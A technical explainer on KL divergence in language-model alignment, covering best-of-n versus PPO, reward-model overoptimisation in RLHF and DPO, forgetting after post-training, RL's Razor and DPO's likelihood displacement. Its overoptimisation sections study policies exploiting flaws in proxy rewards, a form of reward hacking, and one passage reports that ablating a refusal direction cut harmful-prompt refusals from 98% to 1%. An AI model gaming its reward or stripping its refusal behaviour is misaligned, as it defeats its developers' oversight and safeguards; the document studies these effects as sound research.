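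The derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most give the good answer every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer, so it is negligible for long answers and moderate n but may be large for one-word answers.

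Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, choosing the best of 12,500 answers reached a KL of about 8.4 nats, while some PPO runs went beyond 150. Part of that difference comes from how the two figures were calculated, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step changes the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

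Some of this movement is unrelated to the reward. A policy might start writing "for instance" where it used to write "for example", which adds to its KL divergence without making its answers better or worse. The objective doesn't require such changes. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified kind of language model, that best-of-n comes close to the best policy available within a given KL limit. The extra KL in reinforcement learning therefore probably comes from the training process. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy supports this explanation, since it also fell short of the best reward possible at its distance from the reference.

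A KL distance of 10 nats can thus mean heavy optimisation in best-of-n and light optimisation in PPO. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but later reached a higher peak.

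### The same pattern in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model won.

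Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell with distance from the reference model. The models with the weakest constraints often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse as training continued, so completing the pass may produce a worse model than stopping earlier. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was strongly related to the win rate, so these measurements were of little use for detecting the decline.

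Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't settle the curve's exact shape.

Model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiments too.

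Length was a likely cause, because DPO is known to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the win rate at each distance, and at short distances the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. The win rate still rose and then fell as distance increased, and the decline may even have been worse, so the models must have been exploiting something besides length.

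### How much data a given distance needs

One way to go further without running into the proxy's errors is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d (a − b ln d + b ln k),

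which is b × d × ln k more than a single round would give. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version they tried. They got the best results by training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far, but this also increased the amount of data each round, which the prediction doesn't account for.

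Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address the amount of data directly. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy sees the results of M comparisons and picks a suitable answer, staying on average within K nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over the base policy then satisfies

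gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data:

- **The budget.** Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen answer behaves like a random draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. Here it gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
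- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so their expected reward is only average. It can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. The 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average answer.

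Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved the budget limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The data limit is new, and assumes that rewards are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, and the single number p represents this only crudely, so it was unclear whether the law would hold in practice.

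Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy size, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(ln M) curve explained 98.9% and 97.2% for the two larger sizes.

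A curve in ln M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit uses ten reward models, too few to separate such similar curves. The evidence is strong that the achievable reward grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, but weaker that it follows the square root of the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the optimum under a KL penalty. They trained no policies, so their results leave out the extra KL that reinforcement learning uses.

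The law implies that developers should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget gives up some of the improvement that the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about ln 10, or 2.3, more nats, which in best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers. The theory fixes the rate only to within a factor of two, because the best gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends on ln(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast. Because p is unknown, developers can use the law to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one.

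The theory also doesn't predict the fall in gold reward. Its guarantee assumes a proxy that uses the comparisons optimally, and maximising such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, so any budget beyond ln(pM) is wasted but harmless. With the trained proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments, moving too far from the reference lowered the gold reward, so it is safer to set the budget too low than too high.

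Developers also rely on keeping the model close to the reference to protect its other abilities, as Beirami and colleagues note, but none of the curves above measures retained knowledge. They plot a gold model's scores or GPT-4's judgments on the kind of prompt used in training.

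## What knowledge is lost and whether KL distance predicts it

To find out whether a policy that stays close to its reference model keeps its other abilities, researchers have to measure what it has lost. Most compare average test scores before and after training, which is how Ouyang and colleagues detected InstructGPT's losses. But an average can stay level while the model forgets one fact and learns another. If a model forgets who was president in 2006, learning who was president in 1990 doesn't help it answer questions about 2006.

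### Counting losses question by question

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after a stage of training. A question counts as lost if the model answered it correctly before but not after, and as gained if the reverse happened. The change in average accuracy is the gains minus the losses, so it can be small even when the losses are large. When Meta turned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B into an instruction-following model, its accuracy (corrected for guessing) rose from 54.5% to 55.1%. Yet the model lost 10.8% of the questions, about a fifth of those it had known, and gained 11.4%.

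Most such tests are multiple-choice, so some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a before training got (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. If its accuracy afterwards is b, they estimate the losses due to chance as

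(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b),

and subtract this from the observed losses.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no question is newly right. The observed loss is 10 points. The model got 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the questions right by luck, and 30% of its later answers are wrong, so the estimate for chance is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2 points. The corrected loss is 8 points. (Harmon and colleagues put it at about 6% for the same fall in accuracy, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

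The formula probably subtracts too little, because it treats a lucky guess as no more likely to turn wrong than any other right answer. A model that guesses again among four options has a 75% chance of being wrong. If a model scored 80%, guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, and kept the same knowledge, it would go from right to wrong on 5% of the questions between two tests. The formula would remove only 1.3 points of that. Real models seem to repeat their wrong answers more consistently than random guessing would. Even so, INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model apparently almost unchanged by its last stage of training, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4% after correction, so differences of about a point between models mean little.

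### Losses by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests. These are some of the overall results, as percentages of all questions after correction for guessing:

| Training stage | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
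| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, on mathematics alone | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

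In most of these stages, the model lost between 5% and 13% of the questions, and larger models usually lost less. The worst results came from narrow training. OpenMath2 failed on more than half of what it had known, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about code lost 17.7%. OpenThinker2 32B, which was trained on broader data, lost only 2.9%.

Instruction tuning helped most in mathematics, where Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.2% and gained 19.0%. It did the most damage in the groups that Harmon and colleagues call "culture" and "knowledge", where Qwen lost 16.5% and 15.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% and 20.6%. These names are misleading. The culture group consists of two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Questions on history, law and world religions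 are in a "liberal arts" group, where Qwen lost 6.6% and Llama lost 7.6%. Questions on medicine and physics are in a "science and technology" group, where Qwen lost 5.4% and Llama lost 5.9%. The results are therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning especially damages factual knowledge.

### Erased or harder to elicit

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate lost facts from facts that have only become harder to elicit, and they found clear cases of the second. When the options were numbers, some code-trained models answered with the number instead of the option's letter. Others put the answer inside a block of Python. The Qwen coder models appeared to forget a lot when tested with a chat-style prompt, but much of that apparent forgetting disappeared when the researchers first showed them a few worked examples.

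Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mapped where a model stores facts by swapping its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They first recorded the hidden states for a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then gave the model a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced a single hidden state with the matching one from the true statement. If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", the inserted state must have carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and token.

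Post-training hardly altered the maps. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the maps of the base and instruct models was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, one of which came from data used in post-training. When Du and colleagues moved hidden states between the models, states from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but transfers in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently added new ways of representing facts and left the old ones usable.

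Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the hidden states that separate one kind of input from another. The direction that separates true statements from false ones barely changed. A simple classifier built on the base model's hidden states could tell true from false statements using the instruct model's hidden states with 81–99% accuracy, always within four points of a classifier built on the instruct model itself. The direction for refusing harmful requests did change. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Post-training also changes how confident a model is in its next token. They tested whether a known group of confidence-regulating neurons could be responsible, but these neurons were largely the same before and after post-training.

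This is good evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't erase simple facts, but weaker evidence about the losses that Harmon and colleagues counted. Du and colleagues averaged their maps over many statements, so a handful of erased facts wouldn't show, and the location of a city is the kind of fact that appears thousands of times in pre-training data. They also didn't test models known to have forgotten a lot.

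Further training can also do more harm to skills from post-training than to older knowledge. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four finished models on new documents. After training on 5,000 synthetic news articles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 49.9% to 24.5% on hard mathematics problems and from 80.7% to 65.8% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell by less than two points. In general, the more a skill had improved in post-training, the more of it fine-tuning removed. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for the fourth. (Both quantities start from the same post-trained score, so chance errors in that score inflate the correlation somewhat.)

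Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pre-trained state, which in one case improved performance. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on difficult reasoning tasks from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on unrelated news raised it to 53.9%, so the ability had survived post-training and had only become harder to elicit.

### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the best evidence that staying close to the original model on the training prompts also protects its other abilities. It reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks.

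The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning (RL), dozens in all, under a range of settings. The RL models received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

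RL improved performance on the new tasks and left the old scores almost unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, most of all in mathematics. Larger size didn't prevent this, as models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost old abilities when SFT brought them to high accuracy in chemistry. This is compatible with Harmon and colleagues' finding that larger models usually forget less, because that study compared finished models as their developers left them, while Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at the same level of success on a new task.

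To look for the cause, the researchers built a task small enough to train a network on hundreds of times. They trained a small neural network to label pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could receive the label 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

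Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, and the runs from SFT and RL fell on a single curve. A quadratic in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34–58%, and measures of change in its internal activations explained 52–55%. In the language models, a quadratic in forward KL explained 71%. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

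A correlation doesn't show that KL distance itself matters, so the researchers tried to separate distance from training method. In the digit task, they could calculate the labels that were always correct while staying as close as possible to the network's original outputs. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also used SFT to train a model on answers from an RL-trained model, and it reached about the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as RL did. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on which answers the model learns to give than on the training algorithm.

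### Why sampling from the policy keeps it close

SFT and RL differ in at least two ways that might explain the smaller distance. RL trains on the policy's own current answers (on-policy data), and it pushes down wrong answers as well as pushing up right ones. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared all four combinations:

| | Learns from right answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
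|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Answers from another source | SFT | SimPO |

The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting and kept the model closer to the original than the other two did, which also caused more forgetting. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. SimPO is a preference-learning method related to DPO, so these results also give a little evidence about training on fixed preference pairs.

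The mathematical argument is short. Let π₀ be the original model and S the set of correct answers to a prompt, and suppose that π₀ gives these a total probability of π₀(S). Let π₀|S be the original model's distribution over the correct answers alone, rescaled to sum to 1. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q, π₀) = KL(q, π₀|S) − ln π₀(S).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the nearest perfect policy is π₀|S. You can sample from this policy by sampling from the original model and throwing away the wrong answers. A step of RL with rewards of 0 and 1 does something similar with the current policy, sampling answers and making the right ones more probable.

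Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% and a wrong answer 50%. An idealised form of RL keeps A four times as common as B. SFT on demonstrations that always use B makes the model answer B nearly every time.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Idealised RL | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
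| SFT on answer B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.20 | 2.16 |

Both trained policies are right 99% of the time, but the SFT policy is much further from the pre-trained model because the demonstrator happened to prefer an answer that the model rarely gave.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated steps of this kind lead to the nearest perfect policy if the set of possible policies has a particular geometric form. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have this form. They also don't know why a large shift on one task disrupts others.

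Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They measured the average fall in accuracy across the other two tasks and tests of mathematics and safety. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Countdown with SFT, it improved by 25.5 points on the puzzle but lost an average of 36.4 points elsewhere. With GRPO, it improved by 60.4 points with no average loss elsewhere.

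One of their comparisons doesn't fit the theory well. In Self-SFT, the original model writes several answers to each prompt, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. By the argument above, the remaining answers are samples from the nearest perfect policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting. But Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting. After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after SFT on a larger model's answers.

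The likely reason is that training moved the model away from the original, even though the data was close to it. Each prompt had at most five answers, and training on them twice can make a model far more certain of them. When Chen and colleagues generated fresh answers at the start of each pass, forgetting fell to little or none, while accuracy on the target task matched or exceeded that of SFT. If so, on-policy training works partly because the model keeps generating new answers, so each update is based on its current behavior. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model then learned less of the target task.

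Another explanation concerns the training target. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two peaks, an "old" one for existing knowledge and a "new" one for the task to be learned. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the training data to the policy, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence between the policy and its optimum. Both divergences measure distance to the training target, whereas the Razor concerns distance from the starting point. By the time the policy had largely learned the new task, SFT had reduced its overlap with the old peak by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while RL had left that peak almost intact. When the policy could have only one peak, RL lost more overlap than SFT (0.70 versus 0.64). RL also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

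*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar two-peak model that SFT on new data alone eventually gives the old peak no weight. In that analysis, the RL target still contains the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such a comparison changes both the target and the direction of the KL divergence, so it can't show that the direction causes the difference in forgetting. In practice, the objective doesn't protect old behaviour unless the training target represents it.

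The choice of teacher matters for the same reason. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. In its experiments, Qwen3-32B wrote the demonstrations, and a smaller Qwen model trained on them forgot much less than a Gemma model did. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model trained with SFT beat the RL models.

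### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues also measured forward KL in their own experiments. These are their results for two small models, with the average fall in accuracy on other tasks first and the KL divergence second:

| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
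| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest loss in all six comparisons, as the Razor predicts. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six cases. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. Llama moved 70.6 nats on Countdown with GRPO and forgot nothing, while Qwen moved 3.0 nats on MMLU with Self-SFT and lost 14 points. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. The fit may be poor partly because the Countdown values are so much larger than the rest that they dominate the calculation.

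Padmanabhan and colleagues found even less of a pattern. They correlated forgetting with KL on the training documents for two models, two sets of documents and two tests. With the news articles, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. With the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. But each correlation rests on only six training runs, so it would need a magnitude above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the runs used RL, so the comparison also lacks the low-KL, low-forgetting cases that account for much of the pattern elsewhere. The study gives little reason to trust KL for ranking SFT methods, but it doesn't refute the Razor.

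*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) provides a more direct counterexample. Its RL model had a larger KL divergence from the original than its SFT model, yet it did better on earlier tasks and preserved more of the internal circuits behind them. A model can evidently change its answers a lot without disturbing the circuits it uses for other tasks. In their own models, however, Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger changes in answers came with larger changes in internal representations. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the representations' similarity to those of the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means no change.

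Harmon and colleagues dispute the starting point, since they found that SFT and RL cause similar amounts of forgetting. Their closest comparison is between two models built on Qwen2.5 32B. QwQ, which was trained with RL, lost 5.4% of the questions and gained 10.3%. R1-Distill, which was trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, lost 6.0% and gained 10.0%. In another pair with a shared starting model, the RL model lost 21.4% and the SFT model 8.7%, though the RL model often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. None of these comparisons is controlled, because the models differ in data, developer and amount of training.

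The controlled experiments are better evidence that RL causes less forgetting than SFT when both train on the same task and prompts. But Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues all measured forgetting by average scores. A model whose average doesn't change after GRPO may still have lost the ability to answer many questions while gaining as many others, as Llama did in instruction tuning. None of these studies applied the question-by-question measure to matched SFT and RL runs, which would be the natural way to settle the disagreement.

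For now, KL on the new task is useful for distinguishing on-policy training from off-policy training, which uses answers from another source. It is less useful for choosing among off-policy methods, and we can infer little about one task from a KL value measured on another. It is therefore risky to use KL as a substitute for measuring forgetting, as *GFT* (2026) does in part when it compares its method with SFT and GRPO. *GFT* also reports benchmark scores, which are safer evidence.

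### From checkable answers to preferences

Even where the Razor holds, it doesn't show that the usual KL penalty prevents forgetting. The Razor predicts forgetting from forward KL, but the penalty limits reverse KL, which can stay small when the policy stops doing something it used to do. In the digit task the two predicted forgetting almost equally well, but the network had only ten possible labels for each picture. A language model has far more behaviour to lose, and much of it is rare. The theory has the same mismatch, because it explains why RL keeps reverse KL small, but the measured law concerns forward KL.

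Direct tests of the KL penalty are discouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and their RL models still forgot little. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05 and at 0, and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting except when Llama models trained on IFEval. GRPO had little forgetting left to prevent, so a penalty might still help a method that forgets more. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles. The penalty cut the loss in mathematics from 13.4 points to 1.1 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but only from 25.4 points to 22.3 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

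Nearly all of these experiments also reward answers that a program can check, which greatly affects the argument for on-policy training. When every correct answer gets a reward of 1, a policy that is always right can't increase its reward, so training can stop at the always-correct policy nearest to the starting one. A reward model gives no such stopping point, because it scores some acceptable answers higher than others. Without a penalty, the policy keeps moving towards the top-scoring answer, however rare that answer was at the start.

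Chen and colleagues tested whether their models could still hold a conversation using AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, none after SFT on Countdown, and 42.0% after RL. On-policy training on checkable answers can thus preserve the qualities that earlier preference training instilled. This doesn't show that on-policy training on preferences preserves everything else, and InstructGPT's losses are a reason not to assume that it does.

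## How DPO uses the reference model, and where its constraint fails

On-policy training keeps a policy close to its starting point partly because each update uses the policy's own current answers. DPO instead trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without using a separate reward model or sampling answers during training, so it is simpler than PPO and requires less computation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

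DPO includes the reference model in its loss function instead of adding a separate KL penalty. How well the reference model restrains the policy depends on which answers the data contain.

### Deriving the loss

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The two models' probabilities therefore determine the reward of every answer, apart from the term β ln Z. Computing Z would take a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

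r(w) − r(l) = β ln(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π*(l)/π_ref(l)).

The term β ln Z occurs in both rewards and cancels. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π*, and calls the right-hand side the margin, m. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of the choice that the rater made is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−m)).

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and their log-ratios under the optimal policy at β = 1 were −0.71, 0.29 and 3.29. Adding ln Z, which is 0.71, to each log-ratio gives back the three rewards. Leaving out the reward model does not remove errors in the labels, so if the raters' labels contained the same error about C as the earlier reward model, DPO with unlimited comparisons would arrive at the same policy, which gives the bad answer 27% of the time.

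### What β does in DPO

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) for any β. Suppose people prefer one answer 88% of the time. Matching this requires a margin of 2, which means the two log-ratios must differ by 2/β, or 4 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model because a smaller difference is enough to match the same labels.

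Each training step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, both with weight β/(1 + exp(m)). Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore have less effect on the update. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model's text degenerated.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point out that how β affects the size of an update depends on the margin. At the start, the update's weight is β/2, so it is five times as large for β = 0.5 as for β = 0.1. Once the log-ratios differ by 10 nats, the weight is 0.003 for β = 0.5 and 0.027 for β = 0.1, so the larger β gives only about an eighth of the weight. In a short run, a larger β may therefore not simply make the updates smaller.

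### The loss depends only on a difference

With β = 0.1, very different changes to the policy give the same loss:

| Log-ratio of preferred answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Preferred answer is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | unchanged |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.31 | about 150 times more likely |
| 0 | −10 | 1 | 0.31 | unchanged |
| −5 | −15 | 1 | 0.31 | about 150 times less likely |

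In the last row, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31 even though the probability of the preferred answer has dropped almost to zero. The loss fell because the probability of the rejected answer dropped further.

In practice, DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that observed this. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable. The argument assumes that the reference model's answers have the same distribution as the preferred ones, because developers often run SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. The average log-ratio of the preferred answers is then the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers, which equals minus the forward KL divergence.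 This can't be positive, and it becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object to this assumption in *The Importance of Online Data*, arguing that it is more realistic to suppose the reference model wrote both answers in each pair. The formula then applies to the average over preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred ones can become more likely if the rejected ones become sufficiently less likely. A fall in the preferred answers' probability is common but not mathematically inevitable.

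Since probabilities sum to 1, other answers gain whatever these answers lose. For a single long answer, this amount is negligible. The preferred answers that Ren and Sutherland tracked had log-probabilities of around −130, or probabilities of about 10⁻⁵⁶. The loss still matters because the same parameters produce all answers, so lowering the probability of one answer also affects the many others like it.

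### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the preferred answers' probability "likelihood displacement". The paper describes it as benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and as catastrophic if they are much worse.

They first looked for displacement in the simplest case they could build. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. After a short round of SFT on the preferred token, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as little as 3%, and most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the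 probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to long answers, interference between training examples or the model's limited capacity, but none of these can explain a fall when the model trains on one prompt with single-token answers.

Razin and colleagues trace it to how a model scores tokens. The model has a vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector and the last layer's hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction may align more closely with a third token's vector than with either of theirs.

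Take made-up vectors in which the first number stands for negation and the second for plainness: (1, 1) for "No", (1.5, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1). For each unit of movement in this direction, the score of "No" rises by 0.5, the score of "Never" falls by 0.75 and the score of "Yes" rises by 1.5. Three units of movement change the probabilities as follows:

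| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 21% |
| Never | 5% | 0.03% |
| Yes | 15% | 79% |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 680 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

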